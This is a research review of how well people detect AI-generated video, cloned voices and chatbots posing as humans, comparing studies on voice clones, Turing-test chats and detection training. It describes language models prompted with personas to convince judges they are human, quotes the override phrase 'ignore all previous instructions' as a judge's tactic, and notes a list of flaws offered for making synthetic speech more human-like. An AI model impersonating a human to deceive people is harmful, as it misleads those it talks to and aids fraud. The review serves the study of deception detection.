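The fakes used by Groh, Pehlivanoglu and Postiglione all altered real footage. The background was real, and the body and head movements usually were too, so a viewer could notice where the fake part did not fit the rest. The newest generators can produce an entire clip from a written description, with no boundary between real and fake parts. The flaws in such a clip would have to be in how people and objects move, and they could be easier or harder to notice. Postiglione and colleagues caution that fakes from newer diffusion models may pose different challenges.

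The volunteers in *Sure Enough to Share?* did almost exactly as well on video as the Florida students did with clips from 2020, which is some evidence that people aren't just guessing yet. But it doesn't show that motion still helps. To test that, researchers would have to show people the same new fakes as both still frames and moving clips, much as Groh and colleagues did with speeches.

Video calls differ from all these tests because the impostor has to replace a face while talking. The viewer is helped by seeing the face large on the screen, and she can ask the caller to turn his head or hold a hand in front of his face, which might expose a poor swap. But the impostor can sit still, face the camera and blame a bad connection for any flaws. The viewer also usually has no warning that the video may be fake, and without a warning, Groh and colleagues' participants missed most of the fake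 videos. She may also trust the voice more because she can see a face, as perhaps happened to the finance worker in Hong Kong.

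## Synthetic and cloned voices

When people hear only audio, they mistake most voice clones for the person being imitated, and in some experiments they can barely tell clones from real speech. Generic synthetic voices, which don't imitate a particular person, are easier to spot.

### Whose voice it is

In January 2024, an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. A magician had made the recording for $150 with an ElevenLabs cloning service that costs as little as $5 a month. Barrington and colleagues, who describe the case, also used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of their 220 speakers.

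The median listener accepted 83% of the clones as the real speaker, but only 27% of listeners accepted every clone they heard. However, 41% of listeners also rejected at least one genuine match.

Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, asked the same question on a larger scale. They collected 124,876 judgements from 1,290 listeners, using interviews and podcasts with 100 public figures. When a pair involved two different speakers, both had the same gender, age group and broad type of accent. About two-thirds of the judgements concerned artificial blends of two voices. For the other pairs, listeners answered "same person" this often:

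| Pair of clips | Answered "same person" |
|---|---|
| Two parts of one real recording | 91% |
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 59% |
| Real recordings of two speakers | 26% |
| A real recording and a clone of someone else | 27% |

Tang and Groh's listeners matched a clone to the real speaker 59% of the time, and matched two real recordings of the same person 69% of the time. Barrington and colleagues got higher figures, including 91% for two real recordings, probably because their clips were more alike. Their speakers recorded themselves answering one set of prompts, so two clips of the same person probably shared a microphone and a room. Tang and Groh's clips came from different interviews, and listeners often mistook one speaker for two. A slight difference in a stranger's voice is therefore weak evidence of cloning. Listeners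 were only 1.3 times as likely to answer "different people" for a clone (41%) as for a second real recording (31%).

In nearly four-fifths of these trials, the listener could not name the first speaker. Lavan and colleagues expect clones to be less convincing to someone who knows the original well, because people are very good at recognising friends and partners by voice. However, *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) includes, in its review of 12 studies, an experiment in which familiarity did not help much. Researchers cloned the voice of a professor whom the participants knew, and the participants correctly identified the clone only 37% of the time. That result is still poor, though less so than it looks, because participants could also answer "no idea".

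### Whether the voice is human

Barrington and colleagues' listeners achieved a d' of about 0.73 when judging whether single clips were real or AI-generated. Lavan and colleagues also used ElevenLabs, but their listeners did much worse with clones. Each of the study's three experiments had 50 British listeners and used the same 40 recordings of real people reading a sentence aloud. One experiment added 40 generic voices. Another instead added clones of the 40 real speakers, each made from about four minutes of speech. Listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They judged only 41% of the generic voices to be human.

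The third experiment mixed all three kinds of voice. Ivory and colleagues later played the clones and real recordings to a different group of listeners.

| Study | Synthetic voices | Fakes flagged | Real voices flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Clones | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.73 |
| Lavan and colleagues | Generic voices | 59% | 19% | 1.30 |
| Lavan and colleagues | Clones | 42% | 38% | 0.10 |
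| Lavan and colleagues, mixed set | Clones | 30% | 28% | 0.13 |
| Ivory and colleagues | The same clones | 51% | 44% | 0.20 |

(For generic voices in the mixed set, Lavan and colleagues report a d' of 2.93. This looks like an error, since their percentages imply about 0.9.)

Differences in how the clips were prepared may explain why one company's clones gave such different results. Lavan and colleagues regenerated any synthetic clip with an obvious flaw, then removed background noise and breaths from every clip, including the real ones. They reasoned that a deceiver would also discard bad takes. That is fair for the fakes, but real callers breathe and hesitate, and removing those sounds may have made the real voices harder to recognise as human. Barrington and colleagues left more of these sounds in, and some of their speakers were talking freely instead of reading.

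The clones were not hyperrealistic on average, although listeners rated some of them more real than the people they imitated. Before being told that some voices were artificial, listeners rated the generic voices slightly more trustworthy than the human ones (57.9 versus 53.8 on a 100-point scale). They later identified most of the generic voices as AI, so a voice evidently doesn't have to sound human to seem trustworthy.

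How often listeners recognized real recordings as human depended heavily on the other voices in the test. They judged 81% of the real recordings to be human when the other voices were generic, 62% when the others were clones, and 72% when the set was mixed. Lavan and colleagues tested the 81% and 62% groups on the same day in October 2024, so a change in public attitudes cannot explain the difference. Real voices probably sound more human beside obvious fakes, and listeners may start to doubt themselves when the fakes are good.

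### Whether people now trust real speech less

Müller and Choong believe people have become more sceptical of recorded speech in general. They ran an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements of real speech and of fakes from 138 systems. Players heard one clip at a time, could replay it, and learned the right answer after each guess. Müller, Pizzi and Williams had used the same game in *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021) to test 472 people on 13 systems.

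Between the two studies, accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%, while accuracy on fakes hardly changed (72.9% to 71.2%). Growing distrust cannot be the whole explanation, because it would also have led people to catch more fakes. If the 2026 players had been as good at telling the two apart as the 2021 players, and had wrongly flagged 36% of real speech, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes rather than 71%. Calculated from the pooled percentages, d', a measure of how well people distinguish real from fake, fell from about 1.21 to 0.92. A judge with a d' of 0.92 and no bias toward either answer would be right about 68% of the time on both kinds of clip. Poorer discrimination therefore accounts for roughly five of the 8.6 points lost on real speech, and greater suspicion accounts for the rest.

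Even that smaller rise in suspicion may have come from changes to the game's clips. The real clips in 2026 came from different collections, and nobody has tested whether they sound less natural than the old ones. The fakes came from newer systems, and Lavan and colleagues' results show that people can doubt the same real recordings more when the fakes are better.

The proportion of fakes may also have mattered. Müller and Choong designed the game to play a real clip half the time, but the results imply that about 65% of the judgements were of fakes. Overall accuracy was 68.7%, about 65% of the way from accuracy on real speech to accuracy on fakes, and the separate results for groups of systems imply the same proportion. Since players saw the right answer each time, some may have learned that "fake" was the better guess.

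Less practice could explain some of the decline in players' ability to tell real voices from fake ones. Players averaged 32 rounds each in 2021 and 20 in 2026, and people improve as they play. In 2021 accuracy rose from 67% in the first ten rounds to about 80%, where it levelled off. In 2026 it was 67% in the first five rounds and 71% among people who had played more than 15. Both groups chose to play, so neither represents the public. Researchers would have to play the 2021 clips to new listeners to find out whether trust has fallen.

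### Better fakes and the software detector

The steady accuracy on fakes conceals large differences between systems:

| Source of the fake speech | Fakes caught in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Commercial services | 61.3% |
| Language-model systems | 65.9% |
| Older systems that convert a text sequence to speech | 75.4% |
| Flow-matching systems | 76.8% |
| Fakes from ASVspoof 5, a research collection | 85.9% |

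Language-model systems generate speech piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates text. Flow-matching systems gradually turn random noise into speech. A scammer is likely to use whatever is cheap and convincing, so the figure for commercial services is more relevant than the average. That figure and the false-alarm rate on real speech give a d' of about 0.65, close to the 0.73 of Barrington and colleagues' listeners.

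Müller and Choong's software detector was right 94.5% of the time, and did worst on speech from language-model systems, at 83.7%. They warn that such detectors often fail on unfamiliar systems. In the 2021 study, one detector's 95% score was misleading because the detector relied on the silences in the clips, which happened to differ between real and fake speech in that collection. A detector that could not use the silences did about as well as the human players. Müller and Choong compare their 94.5% with a 2021 score of 95.5%, which seems to come from the detector that relied on silences.

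### Skill and confidence

Ivory and colleagues tested whether people who are good at spotting fake faces are also good at spotting fake voices. They gave both tasks to 172 people aged 18 to 30, showing each face for 2.75 seconds and playing each voice once. Participants were right about 65.5% of the faces but only 54.0% of the voices.

People who scored higher on faces scored only slightly higher on voices. Face scores accounted for about 2% of the variation in voice scores, and the relationship was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). Ivory and colleagues take this as evidence against a general ability to detect synthetic media, and advise courts not to assume that an expert on fake images is also an expert on fake audio.

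The advice is sensible, but the test could easily have missed a real link. Each person judged only 40 voices, so luck alone would give their d' scores a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the actual figure was 0.45. Most of the differences between people were therefore probably due to luck, which no other skill could predict. It would take a longer voice test to show whether the two abilities are separate.

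The participants were about as confident about voices as about faces, although they judged voices much less accurately. Ivory and colleagues measured how well confidence separated each person's right answers from their wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.59 for faces and 0.48 for voices. People were very slightly more confident when they were right about a voice (3.83 out of 5) than when they were wrong (3.74). By either measure, confidence is almost useless for predicting whether a judgement about a voice is correct.

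### Scam scripts

Most of these clips were harmless sentences, but in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested the opening 10 to 15 seconds of scam calls. They wrote four scripts, such as a bank warning and a lottery win, and had two human speakers and two synthetic voices deliver each one calmly or urgently. Twenty-two people judged the resulting 16 clips.

Participants were right 37.5% of the time, which Bhatti and colleagues describe as reliably worse than guessing. Yet the reported d' was about zero, which should correspond to a score of about 50%.

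The scoring explains most of the discrepancy. Participants could answer "uncertain", and Bhatti and colleagues counted every such answer as wrong. The results for individual clips imply that between about 11% and 21% of answers were "uncertain". Someone who answered "uncertain" that often and guessed the rest of the time would score between 40% and 44%, so 37.5% should be compared with that range, not with 50%. Participants were right in between 42% and 47% of their definite answers. The d' calculation avoids the problem because it compares how often people answered "AI" for synthetic and for human clips, and "uncertain" doesn't count as "AI" for either.

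This experiment is too small to show that people do worse than chance with scam calls. It had only four voices, and another pair of actors could have changed the result. But it suggests that a scam script didn't make the synthetic voices easy to detect. The most common answer was "human" for six of the eight synthetic clips and "AI" for five of the eight human clips. The nine participants who had taken cybersecurity training misclassified 9.6 clips on average, about the same as everyone else.

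People are often doing something else when they answer a scam call. Gohsen and colleagues tested the effect of distraction by asking 30 people to judge whether newsreaders' voices were real or cloned. A simple memory task did not generally make them less accurate, and they did better when they watched related news footage while listening. These distractions were mild and did not include the stress of a threat to a family member.

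### What people listen for

Synthetic voices used to be easy to recognise. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), early ones often had a robotic tone, unnatural rhythm and breaks between sounds. Most people still listen for these features and treat small imperfections as signs of a human. Among interruptions, Bhatti and colleagues' participants mentioned filler words such as "um" most often, followed by hesitations and pauses.

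| Cue | How listeners tend to use it | Whether it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses and fillers | Hesitant speech is human | Synthetic scam calls that contained them often passed as human |
| Intonation | Expressive speech is human, flat speech is AI | The best and worst of Barrington and colleagues' listeners both relied on it; Ivory and colleagues found no link with accuracy |
| Breathing | Audible breaths are human | The worst of Barrington's listeners relied on it heavily; Ivory's did slightly better if they used it |
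| Pace | Very even speech is AI | Barrington's best listeners mentioned it more often; Ivory found no link |
| Background noise | Odd or inconsistent sound is AI | Neither study found that it helped |

Intonation and accent can influence people's judgments without making them more accurate. In Ivory and colleagues' experiment, people who said they had relied on intonation were more likely to call a voice real, but no more likely to be right. In Lavan and colleagues' study, British listeners were more likely to judge a voice human if it had a British accent rather than an American one, whether or not the voice was synthetic.

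The result for breathing is strange, because Ivory and colleagues used the clips from which Lavan and colleagues had removed the breaths. The editing may have left traces, or people who listened for breathing may have been paying closer attention. The result could also be luck, because with eight cues to test, at least one would show a link this strong with accuracy about one time in eight even if none of them helped.

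Imperfections can still help people recognise real speech. In Barrington and colleagues' study, six recordings were classified correctly by everyone who heard them. All six were real and contained background noise, mouth clicks and several "ums", and five were unscripted. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips and 76.7% for unscripted ones, although the unscripted clips also tended to be longer. The clones' unscripted answers were generated from automatic transcripts of the real speakers' answers. If the transcripts left out some of the "ums", the clones would have sounded more fluent than the real speakers.

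Hesitations are easy to add to synthetic speech. Bhatti and colleagues typed "uh", "um" and repeated words into their scripts, and the synthetic voices read them out. Participants took these hesitations as signs of a human speaker. The human actors read the same scripted hesitations, which may have made them sound less natural than usual.

A cue is useful only if it is more common in one kind of speech than in the other. Suppose that 60% of human callers say "um" in the first ten seconds and 5% of synthetic voices do. Hearing an "um" then multiplies the odds that the caller is human by 12. If developers make "um" equally common in synthetic speech, hearing one doesn't help identify the caller. If they make it more common than in human speech, an "um" becomes a sign of a fake, and anyone who still takes it as a sign of a human will do worse than someone who guesses. The person answering the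 phone cannot know which case applies to the program on the other end.

Developers are also likely to fix the flaws that people notice most. Müller and colleagues explain that developers routinely ask listeners to rate how natural synthetic speech sounds, and can use the ratings to build tools that judge naturalness automatically. Flaws that nobody consciously notices may last longer. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training enabled listeners' brains to register subtle acoustic differences between real and synthetic voices, but the listeners still could not tell which was which.

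## Chat partners and live conversation

In short text chats, judges have picked one well-instructed language model as the human more often than they picked the real person. They did so even though they could use each answer to choose their next question, which ought to make impostors easier to catch than in a recording.

### Why questions should help

Police trainees who held back their evidence showed that questioning works against liars. A judge who suspects a machine can likewise ask for something a person could easily provide but a program could not.

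A question, like any other cue, helps only if people and machines tend to answer it differently. Over a conversation, the evidence can add up. If each answer doubles the odds that the partner is human, three answers multiply them by eight, which takes a judge from 50% to 89% sure. But this works only if each answer provides new evidence. A machine instructed to make typing errors will make them throughout the chat, so the fourth error adds little to the first. A longer conversation helps most if the judge keeps finding new things to test.

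Text also makes impersonation easier because there is no face or voice to imitate. Even so, people have usually shown some skill at judging whether a single chat partner was a human or a bot. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes "Human or Not?", an online game in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats. The bots used invented life stories, slang and deliberate mistakes. Players were right 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. They were therefore right more than 68% of the time with human partners, so their false-alarm rate was below 32% and their d' was at least 0.7.

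In five-minute chats, people found GPT-4 harder to tell from a human than ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the one-partner test by Jones and colleagues flagged GPT-4 as AI 46% of the time and real people 33% of the time, which gives a d' of 0.34. Participants flagged ELIZA 78% of the time, with a d' of 1.2.

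### Five minutes with a person and a machine

Turing's three-party version should be harder for the machine, because the judge has a real person to compare it with. In the largest recent test of this kind, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the published version of their 2025 preprint, gives the full account.

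The participants were 126 psychology students, who earned course credit, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played four games as the judge and four as the human being questioned. The judge saw two chats side by side, sent the first message in each and had up to five minutes. Players took turns, no message could exceed 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies to make their timing plausible. The median conversation had eight messages, so a typical judge got about four answers from each partner before deciding. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

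The language models received one of two prompts. The basic prompt told the model it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. It also included recent news and details that the human players would know, such as which psychology courses were being offered. The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

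| Machine | Students | Online workers | Both groups | Online workers, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
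| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human, so lower figures mean better judges. (The last column comes from a later experiment with a longer time limit.)

The persona made more difference than the model. It doubled GPT-4.5's score and lowered the judges' d' from about 0.5 to −0.9. Without a persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen mention an earlier one-partner test in which people judged GPT-4o human 77% of the time when it had a persona, so its 21% here doesn't show that it was a poor impostor.

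Judges evidently know roughly how chatbots normally write, but giving a model a short description of a character to play is enough to hide that style. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. For now a person usually has to tell them, which is a small obstacle for anyone who wants to deceive.

The researchers chose the persona by trying five prompts and seven models and keeping the most successful combinations. This doesn't inflate the 73%, because they measured it in new games with a plan they had registered in advance. But the figure describes a carefully chosen impostor, like one a fraudster would use, and not an average chatbot.

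Students were better than online workers at identifying every machine. They shared a campus with the human partner and could ask about local slang or places to eat, although most still mistook GPT-4.5 for the human. Age may also have mattered, since the students averaged 21, close to the persona's age, while the online workers averaged 39. Online workers may have found a machine that writes like a teenager more obviously human than a middle-aged stranger who types in full sentences.

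### The questions judges asked

Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking about the partner's day or job. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of all games, and asked whether the partner was human in 19%. Only 12% of games included the tests of knowledge and reasoning that Turing had imagined, such as chess or arithmetic.

Judges were most accurate in games where they said something strange, such as typing random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a language model drop its instructions. Both were rare. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a lot of text about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily imitate it. Fewer people have written about how to react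 when a stranger sends gibberish.

This doesn't yet show that odd messages work. The judges who thought of them may have been better judges anyway, and might have done as well by asking about the weather. Similarly, students asked more logic and maths questions than online workers did, but they were also more accurate with all but one of the other strategies, so their choice of question can't explain much of their advantage. To test whether a strategy itself helps, researchers would have to assign strategies to judges at random. Jones and Bergen suggest studying whether people can learn the successful strategies.

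When judges explained their verdicts, 27% of the reasons concerned language style, such as typing errors, and 23% concerned the flow of the conversation. Many judges reported only a gut feeling. Judges were most accurate when they relied on how directly a partner handled questions, or on the partner not knowing something that "any AI should know". Ignorance is a sensible cue against a chatbot that answers everything, but it will stop working if the prompt tells the model what to pretend not to know. Bergen says the models in this test were already winning by making the mistakes a human would make.

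Neither familiarity with language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently helped people tell AI from humans. But each person judged only four games, so luck would account for most of the differences between individual scores, and a modest benefit from experience could easily have gone unnoticed. Nobody learned after each game whether they had been right, so they also had little chance to improve.

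### How a machine can seem more human than a person

Jones and Bergen explain the preference for GPT-4.5 by judges' expectations of how people and AI chat. A machine can win by chatting the way a judge expects people to and not the way she expects AI to. This helped even ELIZA, which some judges picked because it seemed sarcastic or because, as one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". The well-proportioned faces from StyleGAN2 passed for real in much the same way.

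Picking the partner who seemed less human as the real human would have worked for judges facing GPT-4.5 with its persona. Against ELIZA or GPT-4o without a persona, they would have been wrong nearly four times in five. To know when to use this policy, a judge would need to know what kind of machine she was facing, and she would then have little need for the policy.

Treating the persona's manner as a sign of AI has a deeper problem. The humans in the test were 284 different people, while the machine played one character every time. If one friendly person who was quick with slang had competed against all the others, judges might have picked that person as the human more often too. GPT-4.5 may have resembled someone who seems more recognisably human than most people do. In that case, nothing about its style marks it as a machine, and a judge who learned to distrust that style would also start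 to distrust real teenagers who write the same way.

Jones and Bergen suggest that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. This would be worth testing. If judges then picked out the human about 50% of the time, the model's advantage would have come from the character it was playing. If they still usually mistook the model for the human, or now usually identified it correctly, something else must distinguish it from people playing the same character.

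### Longer games and a different prompt

Five minutes may be too short for a fair test. Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 three-party games with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, using GPT-4-Turbo. The judge sat in a separate room with two laptops, one for each partner, and at the end labelled each "computer" or "human". All but one judge labelled both correctly. With so few games, the true success rate is uncertain, but it is probably at least 86%.

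Temtsin and colleagues also ran Turing's original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman and a judge has to tell him apart from a real woman. Judges were right in 16 of 37 games. As they read Turing, a machine passes if judges identify it no more often than they identify the man, and GPT-4-Turbo failed that test by a wide margin.

Their judges took about 14 minutes on average, and the later experiment by Jones and Bergen tested whether the extra time could be the explanation. They recruited another 205 online workers and made every game last the full 15 minutes, which gave a typical judge about 11 answers from each partner. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 instead. In 396 games, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, both with the same persona prompt as before. The preference for GPT-5 was only just statistically significant, but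 tripling the time did not raise the judges above chance against either model.

It may have helped them a little. Online workers had picked LLaMa-3.1 as the human 65% of the time and ELIZA 27% of the time in the five-minute games, compared with 56% and 17% here. Either change alone could be due to chance, but two in the same direction are less likely to be. The judges here were different people, tested later, so growing experience with chatbots could also explain the improvement.

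The model and its prompt more likely explain the 97%. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and its prompt was almost the opposite of the successful persona. Its instructions described a Canterbury student who writes formally, in no more than two sentences, with frequent grammatical errors and few questions, a style few students use. The prompt also included an instruction to pause before answering, which a language model cannot do by itself, so fast replies could have revealed it unless the chat software added a delay. Jones and Bergen's judges correctly identified GPT-4o without a persona 79% of the time, after only a few minutes.

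Temtsin and colleagues found that the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right. This is weak evidence, because only one judge made a mistake about the computer, and almost all the errors in their analysis came from the man-and-woman game. To separate the effect of time from the effect of the prompt, researchers would have to give the same model both prompts and run short and long games with each. The two studies don't contradict each other. People easily catch some language models in conversation and fail to catch others, and the prompt may explain the difference.

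Another objection is that the judges had little reason to try hard, since neither group in Jones and Bergen's main experiments earned anything extra for a correct verdict. Temtsin's judges received course credit or a small voucher and were nearly always right, so people don't need a prize to catch a poor imitation, though a prize might help against a good one. Expertise might also help, but Temtsin and colleagues excluded people from computer science and philosophy because Turing had said that judges should not be experts on machines.

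In May 2026, Jones and Bergen still listed expert judges, rewards for accuracy and games lasting an hour or more as future work. There seems to be no published three-party test of that kind with a current model. The most recent of these results concerns GPT-5, which dates from August 2025 and is now more than a year old.

Di Maio and colleagues tested group chats, which are common online and let a judge watch how others react. They put 17 people and 19 language models into rooms of four for three minutes at a time. Everyone, including the models, then had to identify the humans without knowing how many there were. People sometimes took models for humans, but the experiment was too small to show whether a group makes the task easier.

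### Partners who know each other

Nearly all these judges were questioning strangers. A friend should be much harder to fool, and Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who are you?*. In their game, the judge chats for up to ten minutes with two partners, a friend and someone pretending to be that friend, and has to pick out the real one.

They first ran it with ten groups of three people who all knew one another. The judges won money for a correct answer but identified their friend in only 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which could be guesswork. They were also far too confident, with an average certainty of 86% when they were right and 72% when they were wrong. Closeness seemed to help both the judge, who had to recognise a friend's style, and the mutual friend who was trying to copy it. The closest group was the only one whose judges failed every time, while the next two closest were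 the only ones whose judges always succeeded.

An AI system then played the impostor, imitating the lead author, with his friends and colleagues as judges. It had his personality scores, a 2,400-word autobiography and a searchable archive of 434,085 messages from about ten years of his conversations. When the judges compared it with the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, so the result doesn't show whether friends can tell the difference. In ten other rounds, the system competed against a friend who was also imitating the author, and judges chose the system seven times. The underlying model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was already old when the paper came out, and each reply took about 25 seconds.

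Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could lose their prize for asking personal questions. Wellyanto and colleagues restricted these questions because asking what somebody gave you for your birthday, for example, would make the game trivial. Their results therefore concern how people recognise a friend's manner without relying on what friends know about each other.

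In another experiment, the Individual Turing Test, acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely the real person was to have written them. Imitations that worked fairly well on strangers failed with acquaintances. Shared knowledge gives a judge something to check besides style, which fits Levine's view of how people discover lies. This check is less reliable if the impostor has messages in which the friends discussed what the judge asks about, such as a birthday present.

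### Talking aloud

On a phone call, a machine has to understand speech, compose a reply and say it convincingly. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a speaker and answer aloud. The nine included versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude.

First, 28 people recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds with the systems. Then 397 listeners played an online game in which they judged recorded dialogues rather than live ones. They decided whether the second speaker was a human or a machine, making 2,968 judgements in all. Some of the dialogues were between two people. In others, speech programs read out both halves of a script in cloned voices.

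Listeners flagged 84% of the speech-to-speech systems and 30% of the real people as machines, a d' of about 1.5. A "machine" verdict nearly tripled the odds that the speaker was one of these systems. No system passed, and listeners took them for human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system and the language. Listeners flagged only 64% of the scripted dialogues (a d' of about 0.9). This suggests that what the systems said and how they responded helped listeners identify them, as did the sound of their voices.

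Listeners recognised real people 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The overall figure was also about 70%, so most of the human dialogues they judged must have been in Chinese, which makes the figures for English uncertain.

Li and colleagues also made the recordings harder to tell apart than real calls would be. They left out many human dialogues in which people interrupted each other, because most of the systems could not do that. They dropped recordings in which a system admitted to being an AI, and evened out the pauses between speakers, which removed the slow replies that someone on a live call could notice. The listeners had only a finished recording, so they could not ask questions or try talking over the speaker, as they could on a live call.

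To find out what made the systems sound artificial, 36 graduate students rated the dialogues on 18 dimensions, from strongly machine-like to strongly human-like. The systems came close to people in remembering what had been said, staying logical and pronouncing words correctly. They did worse on these:

| Aspect of speech | How the systems differed from people |
|---|---|
| Rhythm, intonation and stress | Mechanically regular, with weak or misplaced emphasis |
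| Imprecision and fillers | Few vague words such as "probably", and few "ums" |
| Bodily noise | Little audible breathing |
| Emotion | Flat wording, and an even flatter voice |
| Manner | Too much agreement, thanks and apology |
| Style | Formal, like written text |

Three experts reviewed these ratings knowing which dialogues came from machines, and changed 29% of the scores, typically by about two points on a five-point scale. They may have marked a voice as mechanical partly because they knew it was a machine. The ratings also describe how the recordings differed, which may not be what the 397 listeners noticed. Still, the recordings evidently contained signs that many listeners missed, because a program trained to estimate the same 18 scores from the sound classified 96% of the test dialogues correctly, compared with 73% for the listeners. The program did equally well on recordings from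 other collections.

Listeners who knew most about AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those who knew least. The text chats showed no such advantage. The more knowledgeable listeners may have scored higher partly because they were more suspicious, since about two-thirds of the dialogues involved machines or synthetic voices, and someone who answered "machine" every time would have scored 67%.

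A caller who wants to deceive someone does not need such a system, because voice conversion lets a human speak in somebody else's voice. The systems have probably also improved. All nine date from 2024 or 2025, and Li and colleagues had collected the judgements by mid-September 2025, so their results do not cover later systems. The researchers present their list of flaws as a guide for developers who want to make synthetic speakers more human-like.

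## Whether training, talent or groups improve detection of AI media

Short courses can help people tell AI-generated images from real ones, but some mainly make people more suspicious. A course therefore works only if it raises d' (a measure of how well people tell fake from real), not just the number of fakes they flag.

### Courses on artefacts

Most courses teach people to look for flaws. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested one that took about five minutes. Trainees saw six faces from StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2, with captions describing each one's flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged ten practice faces, with feedback after each. Of the 664 participants, 283 were super-recognisers, who score exceptionally high on tests of recognising human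 faces. Half the participants judged faces one at a time and half judged pairs.

In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues, 2025), 184 people each judged 16 faces. Then 95 of them took a course and the other 89 had a coffee break. Afterwards, everyone judged another 16 faces. The course taught people to examine the ears, eyes, lower face, forehead and hair in turn, and to look for signs such as unnaturally smooth skin or mismatched earrings.

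In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute presentation. Each analyst judged about 40 images before the presentation and 40 after it. The AI-generated images came from diffusion models and included both portraits and people in everyday scenes.

The table gives each figure without training, then with it. For Gray's participants, it covers only those who judged single faces, and the false-alarm rates are estimates based on the published d' and bias scores.

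| Group | Fakes flagged | Real images flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray's typical observers | 31% → 51% | 46% → 51% | −0.49 → −0.07 |
| Gray's super-recognisers | 41% → 64% | 37% → 37% | 0.02 → 0.74 |
| Rehman's trainees | 57% → 79% | 22% → 37% | 0.94 → 1.15 |
| Kamali's analysts | 78% → 86% | 36% → 33% | 1.1 → 1.5 |

In Gray's study, typical observers caught far more StyleGAN3 faces after training, but they ended up flagging half of all faces as fake, whether real or not. Before training, they tended to mistake the fakes for real faces, so their d', a measure of how well they told the two apart, was negative. Training raised it only to about zero, which is no better than guessing.

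Training did help the super-recognisers. They caught more fakes without mislabelling more real faces, so when a trained super-recogniser called a face fake, the odds that it was fake rose by about 70%, compared with about 10% when an untrained one did.

The course did more than make people suspicious, because trained participants also did better when they had to pick the fake from a pair of one real and one fake face. A general leaning towards "fake" could not help them in that task. Super-recognisers were right 54% of the time without training and 64% with it. Typical observers were right 42% of the time without training and 48% with it, still slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

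Gray and colleagues compared trained participants with different, untrained people. They did not test anyone again later, so they don't know how long the benefit lasts. Trained participants also took about twice as long over each single face (3.0 seconds instead of 1.6 for typical observers). Some of the benefit may have come from looking longer, but the study couldn't check this because it had no group that was only told to take its time.

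### Suspicion and real improvement

Rehman's trainees were right 71.1% of the time after the course, compared with 68.3% for the control group, who had coffee instead. The 2.8-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the trainees' accuracy on fakes and on real faces changed much more, in opposite directions. They caught 79% of the fakes, 22 points more than before, but also wrongly flagged 15 points more of the real faces. If they had become this much more suspicious without getting better at telling fakes from real faces, they would have caught about 73% of the fakes, so suspicion accounts for roughly 16 of the 22 points.

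The result also depends on which program made the fakes. Half came from StyleGAN2 and half from a diffusion model. Trainees caught 25% of the StyleGAN2 faces before the course and 63% afterwards, while the coffee group stayed at about 24%. The trainees' d' for these faces, which accounts for their extra false alarms, rose from about 0.1 to 0.7. They caught 89% of the diffusion faces even before the course, and their d' for those stayed at about 2.0. The course therefore seems to have taught people something about the harder fakes. However, each half of the test contained only four faces from each program, so the result might differ with other faces.

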